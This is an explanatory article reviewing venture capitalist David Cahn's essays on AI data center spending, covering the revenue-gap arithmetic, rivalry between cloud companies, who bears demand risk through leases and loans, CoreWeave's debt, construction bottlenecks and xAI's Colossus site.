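# David Cahn's essays on AI capital spending and data centers

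## What are these essays, and what question do they start from?

David Cahn is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Since September 2023 he has published short essays about spending on AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. In the first essay he asked who would ultimately pay for the equipment. In later essays he wrote about construction, competition between the biggest buyers, and risk, but he continued to rely on the arithmetic from the first.

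Cahn came to the subject from software investing. He joined Coatue Management, another investment firm, in 2018 and worked on its stakes in companies such as Snowflake and Databricks. On Sequoia Capital's profile page, *David Cahn*, he writes that after Coatue made him a partner he "went all in on AI and developer infrastructure", leading investments in the AI company Runway and in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He was 27, and general partner and chief operating officer of Coatue's venture business, when Sequoia hired him in February 2023. Axios, in *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023), took the move as a sign that venture firms wanted more expertise in AI and data.

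Cahn writes mainly for founders. Several of the essays end with his email address and an invitation to anyone building an AI company, and most of his advice is about what to build. He also writes for other investors, and his warnings are addressed to them. He wrote in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) that overbuilding, if he turned out to be right about it, would "cause harm primarily to investors".

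Cahn published all the essays below on Sequoia's website except the last, which appeared in his Substack newsletter. "CapEx", in one of the titles, is short for capital expenditure, or capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Here those assets are mostly data centers and the chips in them.

- September 2023, *AI's $200B Question*: the first version of the revenue calculation.
- June 2024, *AI's $600B Question*: the same calculation, with chip sales three times as high.
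- July 2024, *AI is Now Shovel Ready*: five predictions about a boom in data center construction.
- July 2024, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*: how rivalry between Microsoft, Amazon and Google speeds up their spending.
- Early August 2024, *Steel, Servers and Power*: why building well may matter more than research in the next phase of AI.
- Later in summer 2024, *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*: who loses money if customers turn out not to want the capacity.
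- December 2024, *AI in 2025*: a forecast that capital spending would begin to level off.
- June 2025, *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*: talent as the new bottleneck, with the revenue figure now at $840 billion.
- December 2025, *AI in 2026*: delays for data centers, alongside fast adoption by users.
- July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question*: the calculation once more, at $1.5 trillion.

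In 2024 Cahn wrote first about missing revenue, in the $600 billion essay, then about the physical work of building, in *Shovel Ready*, and only then about the motives of the companies doing it, in *Game Theory*. A year later he listed *Game Theory* straight after the $600 billion essay and ahead of *Shovel Ready*. But *Shovel Ready* calls the $600 billion essay "my last piece", and Sequoia's page for the series, also titled *AI's $600B Question*, lists those two in that order. The dates of outside sources also fit, since This Week Health's digest entry *AI is Now Shovel Ready* (2024) is dated 17 July and the blogger Simon Willison (2024) quoted *Game Theory* on 28 July. *Steel, Servers and Power* followed within days. It mentions that Google had announced the return of the AI researcher Noam Shazeer "on Friday", which puts the essay in early August, and 20VC's podcast episode *Sequoia's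 David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024) covered the same themes on 4 August.

### From Nvidia's sales to required revenue

Cahn starts from Nvidia's sales to data centers. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, so these sales are a convenient gauge of how much AI equipment the world is buying. He uses the company's run-rate, which is one quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. In June 2024 he used a forecast of about $150 billion a year. *The AI Hype*, from Foundation Capital, another venture firm, identifies this as Nvidia's projected data center run-rate for the fourth quarter of 2024.

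He then doubles the number twice. GPUs account for about half the cost of an AI data center, Cahn reckons, and energy, buildings, backup generators and the like make up the rest, so $150 billion of chips implies $300 billion in total. The second doubling is for gross margin, the share of a company's sales left after it has paid the direct costs of what it sells. A company that wants a 50% margin has to sell its product for twice what the computing cost. The June 2024 case therefore runs:

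$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

This is the required revenue, the amount that end customers (the people and businesses who ultimately pay for AI products) must spend to justify one year of purchases.

In general, required revenue is N / (s × (1 − m)), where N is Nvidia's run-rate revenue, s is the chips' share of total cost and m is the AI companies' gross margin. Cahn sets s and m at one half each, which gives 4N. Changing either assumption changes the result considerably. If chips made up two thirds of the cost, the June 2024 total would be $450 billion. If AI companies instead had a 30% margin, it would be about $430 billion.

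Cahn has some support for the first of these ratios. In 2023 he attributed the entire non-chip half to energy, and commenters objected. He replied in a footnote to the June 2024 essay that Nvidia had reached the same ratio in a presentation to analysts in October 2023, a few days after his first piece. He offers no comparable evidence for the 50% margin, and its meaning has changed. In the first essay it covered only the business using the chips (his examples included Starbucks and Tesla), with no profit for the cloud companies that rent computing to others (Microsoft, Amazon and Google). He wrote that the total would have to be even higher for them to earn a return. By July 2026 he was describing the same 50% as a margin "across the hyperscaler and the AI product company" (hyperscalers are the biggest data center operators).

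If the cloud companies want a 30% margin on their $300 billion of costs, they must charge about $430 billion. AI companies that want a 50% margin must then sell about $860 billion worth of products. Cahn's factor of four is best treated as a round number, useful for showing the scale of the problem and tracking it over time.

The starting figure matters at least as much. Nvidia sold about $19 billion of data center GPUs in the first quarter of its 2025 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. At that pace, the formula gives roughly $300 billion. The other half of the $600 billion depended on growth forecasters expected by the end of the year.

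In July 2026, Cahn wrote that he expects the formula, which had overestimated what customers have to pay, to increasingly underestimate it. The formula starts from Nvidia's revenue, so it leaves out custom chips such as Google's TPUs, and rising memory prices are adding to the cost of a data center beyond the GPUs.

### Revenue over a lifetime

The $600 billion is what customers must pay over the working life of the equipment bought in one year. Comparing it with one year's sales of AI products makes the shortfall look several times too large, but many readers have done so. Tom's Hardware reported that AI companies would have to earn "about $600 billion per year", and Foundation Capital described a gap that the industry must fill every year. Cahn wrote "lifetime revenue" in 2023 and used the word "lifetime" again in 2026, but he left it out of the June 2024 essay that made the argument famous.

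Cahn looks three to four years ahead when he discusses how fast chips lose their value. Spread over four years, the $600 billion comes to roughly $150 billion a year. That is still far more than the $3.4 billion a year that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was then taking in, and Cahn says OpenAI had most of the AI revenue.

The yearly reading is right if companies keep buying the same amount of equipment every year, though not for a single year's purchases. By the fourth year, they have four generations of equipment running, and each has to bring in $150 billion a year, for a total of $600 billion.

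Cahn's own estimate of the shortfall depends on the assumption of steady buying. In 2023 he credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each in AI revenue, and six other companies, including Oracle and Tesla, with $5 billion each. He called these figures "dummy assumptions" and meant them to be extremely generous. With another $1 billion from OpenAI, the total came to $71 billion. Subtracting that from $200 billion left what he called a hole of more than $125 billion.

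But the $71 billion is revenue for one year, while the $200 billion is the revenue required over the life of the chips. Four years of the same sales would total $284 billion, enough to justify everything bought in 2023, but not another $200 billion requirement in 2024 and another in 2025. The $500 billion hole that Cahn found in June 2024 comes from the same kind of subtraction. It is valid only as a claim that revenue at that level could not support purchases at that level year after year.

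The most common objection to Cahn's first essay was that GPUs are like railroads, and that demand will follow once they are built. Cahn agreed that the demand would come but questioned who would profit from it. The owner of a railroad between San Francisco and Los Angeles can set prices because there is only room for a limited number of lines. GPU time is becoming a commodity as new sellers enter the market, and in businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, competition tends to push prices down to the running costs, as it has for airlines. Track also keeps its value better than GPUs do. Nvidia had announced the B100 chip, with 2.5 times the performance of the H100 for 25% more money, and Cahn thought buyers were overestimating what their H100s would be worth in three or four years.

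This last point affects the arithmetic, because if newer chips push old ones out of use after three years, the same $600 billion has to come in at $200 billion a year. The point also explains why a warning about overbuilding could be good news for Cahn's main readers. The chips' owners would take the loss, while startups renting the chips would get cheap computing.

### What Sequoia stands to gain

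Sequoia has invested on several sides of this question, and Cahn has been open about part of that interest. In 2023 he wrote that startups with real customers could fill the revenue gap, and added, "We want to invest in these companies."

The firm owns stakes in AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. Entrepreneur India's *2025 to Test AI Ideas for Viability* (2024) named it as an investor in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and 'reindustrialization'* (Dina, August 2026) reported that the firm had recently raised its stake in Anthropic, after leaning toward OpenAI and xAI. Cahn's own portfolio includes Flapping Airplanes, a lab working on models that learn from less data, which he first backed in 2025.

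An investor in AI labs has reason to believe that AI revenue will grow quickly, because the labs' value depends on it. It also has reason to want the Big Tech companies (the three cloud companies and Meta) to keep building data centers, because labs need the computing power. Cahn's firm is such an investor, but his main claim, that revenue is far behind spending, conflicts with the first interest and could harm the second.

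Sequoia's application startups build products on other firms' models and pay for computing as they go. Cahn wrote in December 2024 that such startups "benefit from overbuilding" because they consume computing and do not produce it. In June 2025 he named Harvey, Sierra, Clay and several others as companies making good use of cheap computing, and said that Sequoia's ambition was to back as many of this kind as possible. An investor in such companies has less reason to worry about a glut. Sequoia might also want founders and rival investors to hear that infrastructure is a poor place to make money and applications a good one, which is roughly what Cahn told them, and it pays less for new stakes when enthusiasm cools. These interests don't make his argument wrong, since cheap computing does help the companies that buy it, but his optimistic claim that overbuilding amounts to a subsidy for startups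 deserves as much checking as his pessimistic claims.

By contrast, in August 2026 Sequoia committed $10 billion, the largest commitment in its 54 years, to AI and what it calls reindustrialization, which covers manufacturing, defense, robotics, energy and the return of supply chains to the United States. Dina describes this as an extension of a $7 billion fund that Sequoia raised earlier in the year. *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, in The Information, recounted how the firm's partners courted Etched, a startup that designs AI chips. Sequoia's website now has a page for Etched, but that doesn't prove a current stake, because the site also keeps pages for old investments such as Apple. In 2026 Cahn also took on Form Energy, which makes energy technology for the electric grid.

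Companies that supply power, factories or chips do better the longer the building boom lasts, so an investor who owns stakes in them might be tempted to see the boom as durable and to play down the chance that Big Tech companies will suddenly stop ordering. The $10 billion commitment and the Form Energy investment came two years after *Shovel Ready*, in which Cahn asked to hear from founders in energy and industry. Those holdings therefore cannot have influenced what he wrote in 2024, but they could influence anything he writes from now on.

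## Why do the cloud companies keep spending, and who bears the risk?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all kept raising their spending, even though anyone at these companies can do the revenue arithmetic. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, on Sequoia Capital's website, Cahn explains this largely by their rivalry, with each company building faster than it would alone because the other two are building.

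Cahn asks readers to imagine that they know AI will matter as much as the internet, and that they control the only AI company in the world. He thinks they would take their time. They would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs and adjust their designs. They would build power plants in the right places and put the data centers near fiber-optic cables. They wouldn't commit to several years of purchases at once, because the models will change, and so will the data centers they need.

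Someone can expect AI to achieve enormous things and still think that companies are building data centers too fast. Cahn writes that the dispute is "about speed, not about magnitude". Optimism about AI can even be a reason to build more slowly, since faster progress makes today's data centers obsolete sooner. Once every big company has a cluster (a group of chips linked to train one model) of 100,000 GPUs, it will have to find other work for its smaller clusters of 25,000 and 50,000.

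In Cahn's view, the cloud companies have to move quickly because they have a business to defend. He put the cloud market at $250 billion, about as large as the market for subscription software, and AI could either enlarge it or let a competitor take it. When Microsoft or Amazon spends more, the other has reason to follow. Each increase is easy to justify because the companies can afford it, and they grow more confident in the bet as they commit more money. Land, power and workers are also scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival. Cahn saw desperation among smaller companies.

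He also suggests a defensive motive. If companies must risk huge write-offs (admitting that an asset is worth less than it cost) to compete in AI, then only the richest can compete, and for them building too much "may be perfectly rational".

This last argument has held up poorly. Heavy spending keeps outsiders away only if they can't get funding elsewhere. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud (a newer company that rents out GPUs and often borrows heavily to buy them), found lenders, and Microsoft is one of its main customers. By the end of September 2026, it had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

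### A game with two companies

Cahn calls the race "game theoretic" but gives no payoffs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Two cloud companies, A and B, each choose to wait or rush. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B waits, A earns 12 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 6 by rushing and 3 by waiting. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same numbers, so both rush. They earn 6 each instead of the 10 each they would have earned if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

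If demand is so strong that both companies do well even after rushing, each 6 becomes an 11. Rushing is still the best choice, but it now leaves both companies better off than if they had both waited. They behave as they did before, but there is no longer a dilemma. Record spending therefore can't show by itself that rivalry has pushed any company into a mistake, because that also depends on what the companies get for the money.

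The result also depends on the 3, which is what a company earns by waiting while its rival rushes. It is low because the land and power are already taken when the latecomer builds. But a latecomer also gets better chips, a building designed for them, and a clearer idea of what customers want. If those advantages raised the 3 to 7, with the 6 restored, waiting would be the best reply to a rival's rush, so one company would build early and the other would wait. The race Cahn describes therefore depends on the scarcity of land and power outweighing the benefits of waiting.

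### Demand or rivalry?

Another explanation is that the companies are building because customers want the capacity. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply", according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48%, and Google Cloud's had more than doubled. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, attributes the cut to other companies delivering capacity late.

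Executives have an incentive to describe demand as strong, so rental prices are a better test. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracked one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, the chip that buyers were competing for in 2023. The price rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long contract, had sold out for every type of GPU, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and helps arrange rentals, but later figures also suggest strong demand. An index of neocloud transactions was at $2.74 for the H100 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and advertised prices were higher.

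These prices are evidence against Cahn's June 2024 warning that H100s would lose value faster than buyers expected. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, with some renewals running through 2028. A cluster too small for the next leading model can still make money on other work.

Rivalry could still be driving spending when demand is strong, because the race creates some of that demand. SemiAnalysis describes a loop in which neoclouds see prices rising and buy hardware before it gets more expensive, which worsens the shortage. Customers who had secured on-demand GPUs refused to give them up. AI labs sign most of the largest contracts and pay for them partly with investors' money. Sold-out GPUs are therefore good evidence that labs want them, but weaker evidence that the people using the labs' products will eventually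 pay enough to cover the cost.

The cloud companies have also locked in years of purchases, which Cahn's lone AI company would avoid doing. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, by Fitzgerald's account, against planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year. The commitments include energy and inventory as well as equipment, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the commitments are more than four times the planned spending.

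On Amazon's October earnings call, an executive came close to restating Cahn's thought experiment, saying it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". The executive added, "We can fund this plan", much the same justification Cahn had described two years earlier.

Fitzgerald calculates that the four Big Tech companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. Over the same year, their combined twelve-month free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

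Demand better explains why new capacity fills up at once, while rivalry better explains why the companies commit so far ahead. Still, long waits for chips and power would push even a monopolist to commit somewhat early. The payoff from rushing has turned out higher than Cahn feared, but nobody can yet tell whether it is above the 10 in the example, because that depends on what the equipment earns over its whole life.

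### Did computing become cheap?

Cahn expected startups to benefit whichever explanation was right. He saw overbuilding as a subsidy to them, and he thought competition among the cloud companies would keep down API prices, the prices developers pay to use a model in their own software.

People who rent GPUs directly have received little of this subsidy. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks providers' posted on-demand prices. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 through 2023, including the H100. Only the oldest group became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and sellers changes from month to month, so the direction of the increases is more reliable than their exact size.

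But many startups buy answers from a model instead of renting GPUs, and the price of those answers has fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for the group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

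Both trends can hold at once because the computing cost of a task has two parts:

cost of a task = price of a GPU-hour × GPU-hours the task needs

Suppose the price of a GPU-hour rises by 40% in a year while the cost of a task falls 13-fold. If profit margins stay the same, the task must need about one-eighteenth as many GPU-hours (13 × 1.4 ≈ 18). More efficient models can account for much of that saving, and newer chips for some of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

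A startup's gains from this are limited. The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, so a company that always needs the newest model doesn't get the full drop. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to about fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Some sellers may also be charging less than their costs, with their investors covering the difference.

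Cahn was right that startups would get cheaper AI. He was probably also right that competition would help, since Roodman and Bye think rivals and better technology soon erode the premium on a new level of performance. But he was wrong about spare capacity. There was almost none in 2026, and startups saved money even though GPUs had become more expensive.

### Passing the risk along

*The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* gives part of the reason there has been no glut. In it, Cahn asks who bears what he calls demand risk, the risk of having paid for capacity that customers turn out not to want. Every company in the supply chain would like to keep the profits from AI and leave this risk to someone else.

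Nvidia wants TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, to build as many factories as possible, but TSMC would be stuck with them if orders fell. Cahn therefore expected TSMC to build less than its customers asked for. Makers of diesel generators and cooling systems were just as wary of doubling their capacity until the cloud companies promised to buy years of output in advance. The people and businesses that use AI carry no such risk, because they can switch to another model or stop paying.

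In 2026 SemiAnalysis listed TSMC's advanced manufacturing capacity and memory chips among the items in short supply. Suppliers' caution slowed the arms race. If they had been as willing to gamble as the cloud companies were, there might have been more computing capacity than anyone wanted.

Most of the risk ended up with Big Tech. One of Cahn's four examples of how this happened is the stockpiling of GPUs. The cloud companies bought chips early for fear of falling behind, while a careful company would have put up an empty building and installed chips as customers arrived. The cloud companies paid for the chips at once and then bore the loss in value as newer ones came out.

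Big Tech companies also take on risk through long leases. Developers such as CyrusOne, QTS and Vantage build data centers for them, but start work only after the tenant has signed for 15 or 20 years, and set the rent so that the lease alone returns their investment. Under a hypothetical $6 billion lease over 15 years, the tenant would owe $400 million a year. If half the building stood idle, it would still owe the full rent, so each unit of capacity in use would cost twice as much as planned. If demand disappeared after five years, it would still have $4 billion to pay. The developer would collect the same rent in either case, while the tenant's own customers may be free to leave at short notice.

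Cahn's third example is loans that don't appear on Big Tech's balance sheets. Another company borrows to buy GPUs, and a Big Tech company guarantees that it will rent them. Cahn found that many lenders considered this no different from lending to Big Tech. The Big Tech company pays rent over time instead of a large sum up front, but it is still liable.

His last example is the AI labs, whose largest source of funding in 2024 was Big Tech. If a lab failed, Big Tech stood to lose both as an investor and as a supplier of computing. Cahn called the arrangement "fragile". If the big companies lost confidence, demand would fall steeply throughout the supply chain.

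### Who holds the risk in 2026?

Big Tech still holds much of the risk. Meta owns only 20% of a venture that is building a data center in Louisiana, but it has agreed to leases that begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion. It has also guaranteed the property's future value, with a threshold of about $28 billion that declines over time. Meta put its maximum possible loss at $46 billion, including its own investment and future funding, in a filing described in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The guarantee goes further than the leases Cahn described, because Meta takes on risk that the building's owners would otherwise bear after the tenant leaves.

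Loans backed by Big Tech contracts have also continued. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against its chips and a contract with Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued Meta's contracts with CoreWeave at $19 billion or more. The loan was rated investment grade, although CoreWeave's ordinary bonds are rated junk, meaning that rating agencies see a substantial risk of default. The following month Hut 8, a data center developer, sold $3.25 billion of investment-grade bonds for a site tied to Google, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. SemiAnalysis describes a similar arrangement in which a cloud company rents capacity from a neocloud and resells it to an AI lab, taking a share of the revenue in return for putting its credit behind the deal.

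CoreWeave's investors lack this protection, and their holdings lost value in October 2026. Bond buyers had accepted a yield of 9.675% in June. EconoTimes reported that the yield rose to about 15% in the week to October 16, which means buyers would take the bonds only at a steep discount. Insurance against a default cost nearly 11% of the insured amount per year. The company's shares fell more than 15% in one day.

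In *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its* (Edwards, 2026), Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns a stake in CoreWeave, defends the company in an interview. CoreWeave has "take-or-pay" contracts, so its customers owe the money even if they leave the GPUs idle, and Schlossman thinks Microsoft, a major customer, is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Cahn also argues that Big Tech absorbs the risk, but Schlossman has a financial interest in making that case. The contracts protect CoreWeave less when the customer is OpenAI, another major client, which can pay only as long as it has enough revenue or can raise more money.

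Take-or-pay contracts also don't protect a provider that fails to deliver. In September Oracle sent a "force majeure" notice, which invokes events outside a company's control, to the developer of a giant data center in New Mexico over worries that the site wouldn't be ready in 2028. Edwards took this as a sign that customers may have legal ways out.

In August CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Its earlier loans had generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. No Big Tech company has agreed to take the demand risk for roughly the last two years of this loan, so the lenders depend on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding new ones at a similar price.

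But a lack of customers didn't cause the October scare. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Its operating income was only $207 million, while its interest expense was $846 million. Its debt had grown from $35.6 billion to $46.9 billion in three months. A company can fill its data centers and still struggle if it has borrowed too much to build them. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs.

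In November CoreWeave said it didn't plan to issue more unsecured parent-company debt at such yields through 2027. It turned to its customers for money again, and expected $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers paid something in advance on 70% of the year's deals, and in some cases the full value of the contract. A customer that pays early takes on the risk that CoreWeave will fail before it delivers.

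Dina reported that CoreWeave was also preparing a loan tied to customer contracts, with a likely yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its junk bonds were paying. The gap shows roughly how much less lenders charge when a customer's contract backs the debt. Cape Fear Advisors found in the loan agreements that cash from each deal goes first to repay that deal's loan, and the parent company has to pay its other debts from what remains. If customers declined to renew, CoreWeave's shareholders would take the first losses, followed by the owners of its unsecured bonds.

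## What does it take to build AI data centers, and did construction decide the race?

CoreWeave can't earn its contracted revenue until its data centers are running, so its investors depend on how fast people can build. In summer 2024 Cahn wrote two essays about that work. In *AI is Now Shovel Ready*, Cahn made five predictions:

- AI would transform energy, with new solar plants, better batteries and a revival of nuclear power.
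- Some cloud companies would adapt too slowly to new kinds of data center, and "new industrial AI players" would fill the gap.
- Within six months there would be many headlines about delays, because of liquid cooling, cluster size and access to power.
- Construction would stimulate the economy and create jobs in steel, energy, trucking and building.
- The cloud companies' computing would get cheaper, to the benefit of startups.

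Cahn was half right about computing prices, since GPU rental prices rose while answers from models became much cheaper. The rest of the list has held up somewhat better.

Data centers have changed what power companies sell and build. *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), a memo for investors by Galileo Research, reports that Amazon has a 17-year contract for 1,920 megawatts (MW) from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cahn expected most of the new supply to come from solar and wind, and he didn't mention natural gas. But the utility Entergy plans ten gas plants for Meta's campus in Louisiana, totaling 6.7 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Many developers also want their own power source. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) of the research firm Sightline Climate found that projects that generate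 some or all of their power on site made up less than 10% of all projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

New builders did appear. Galileo Research reproduces estimates from Wells Fargo and BloombergNEF in which seven neoclouds grew from 0.1 GW in 2023 to 2.2 GW in 2025, and reach 7.4 GW in 2026. That would be about 11% of the capacity of all the large operators covered. But the older companies haven't been as clumsy as Cahn feared. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis' forecast of what Big Tech would build for itself in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months.

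Several of the delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe involve newcomers. DataOne, a developer with no record of building data centers in the United States, promised the neocloud Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The shell went up remarkably fast, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. DataOne needed ten or eleven months for the first 50 MW, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast for the industry.

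The headlines about delays that Cahn predicted appeared a little later than he expected. In its results for the last quarter of 2024, Core Scientific, which was building data centers for CoreWeave, reported permit problems and a redesign for Nvidia's new GB200 systems. In November 2025, The Information reported that many gigawatt-size sites were running late and that people in the industry had started blaming each other.

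The stimulus is harder to judge. Suppliers have certainly gained. According to Galileo Research, the gross margin of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, rose from 28.4% in 2022 to 37.8% in late 2025. Construction workers have gained too. Big Tech companies were paying inflated wages and providing housing in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and Oracle have a giant site. But the construction industry was short of 439,000 workers, according to *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, an article by the vendor Introl. When labor is that scarce, some of the money raises wages and prices or pulls people away from other projects, so data centers add less to the economy than companies spend on them.

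### From land to a trained model

*Steel, Servers and Power*, on Sequoia Capital's website, is about why construction had become the slow part of AI. A company that wanted to go from 15,000 GPUs to 25,000 could find room in an existing data center. Cahn expected the next models to need about 300,000 GPUs, and a cluster that large needs its own building. Construction would take 18 to 24 months and training another 6 to 12, for a total of two to three years.

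A developer first buys land where it thinks it can get power. Once a Big Tech company signs a lease worth $2 billion to $10 billion in total, the developer borrows against it and hires a general contractor. The contractor hires subcontractors, and they recruit the workers, who often move to a small town and live in hotels. Labor is a huge part of the cost. The crews start with steel and concrete and finish about two years later with industrial equipment and GPUs. Meanwhile, the tenant negotiates with its own suppliers for diesel generators and liquid cooling. A Big Tech company that builds for itself also does the developer's job.

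Steel and concrete are now seldom the slowest part of building a data center. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the whole process can take more than four years from buying the land, and that a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Introl puts the wait for a power transformer at 128 to 144 weeks, and for switchgear, the equipment that controls and cuts off current, at 45 to 80 weeks.

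A site can open only when its slowest part is ready. If the building takes 18 months and the transformer takes 30, a company that orders both on the same day will have a finished building without power for a year. Experienced builders therefore order transformers while still planning the project, and pay in advance to hold their place in the queue. Some buy from Chinese manufacturers, or use factory-built modules that need fewer skilled workers on site. Cahn's estimate of 18 to 24 months is fair for a company that has already secured its power and equipment.

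Cahn took Big Tech's latest earnings as a sign that the race had begun. Annualized capital spending had risen from $138 billion to $229 billion in a year, and he treated the extra $91 billion as a rough measure of new AI data center construction. He expected results from this spending between late 2025 and early 2026, which would show whether larger models could bring in new revenue.

By Cahn's own figures, a project that broke ground in August 2024 would finish between February and August 2026, and its first model would follow between August 2026 and August 2027. That was too late for his date, which only sites already well under way that summer could meet.

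### xAI, the fastest builder

Cahn's strongest claim in the essay was that "construction efficiency may matter more than research breakthroughs". Elon Musk's xAI is the obvious test, because nobody built faster. According to Galileo Research, it assembled 100,000 GPUs in 122 days at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, and doubled the number in another 92 days. In *AI in 2025*, which Sequoia Capital published in December 2024, Cahn called xAI "the pace setter for data center scaling". He thought it was well placed if scale proved to be all a lab needed.

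xAI saved time by not putting up a new building. It retrofitted a warehouse, the kind of shortcut Cahn thought the industry was outgrowing. Colossus 1, as people now call it, eventually held more than 220,000 GPUs, which is still short of the 300,000 he had in mind.

For a while the speed seemed to pay off. In 2025 xAI's Grok 4 ranked first on an index of AI models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. By the following spring Grok had fallen well behind. In May, Newman (2026) wrote in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that xAI was too unimportant a player to make use of Colossus 1 and was handing it to Anthropic.

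Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 MW, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had by then acquired xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's filing to go public, quoted in Willison (2026). That comes to nearly $45 billion, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

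xAI was still developing its own models despite the lease, and was training Grok 5 at a larger site, Colossus II. The filing shows that Anthropic's contract covers capacity there too, and Willison said in June that Google had also bought capacity from xAI.

Then Grok caught up. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5, released in July, with Cursor, a coding startup it had acquired, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, 23 points above Grok 4.3, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models at 62 and 63. Grok had gained five of those points in little more than a month, so the August ranking is a poor guide to the order in December. But it does show that Newman was wrong to write Grok off, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) made the same point about Meta, which Newman had also written off.

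Grok fell behind while xAI had Colossus 1 to itself, and recovered after xAI leased it out. The amount of computing power xAI owned can't explain both changes. Colossus II and the Cursor team probably each contributed to the recovery, but public information doesn't show how much each did.

Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in August and owned no data centers, but it needed other companies to build them. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for tenfold. It had been limiting how much customers could use, and on the day it announced the SpaceX deal, it doubled one of the main usage limits on its coding product for paying subscribers. A lab can rent data centers if other companies have built enough of them, and a strong model brings in the revenue to pay the rent.

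xAI's speed has been worth a great deal to SpaceX as a landlord. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported. Anthropic's full fee would account for nearly half of that.

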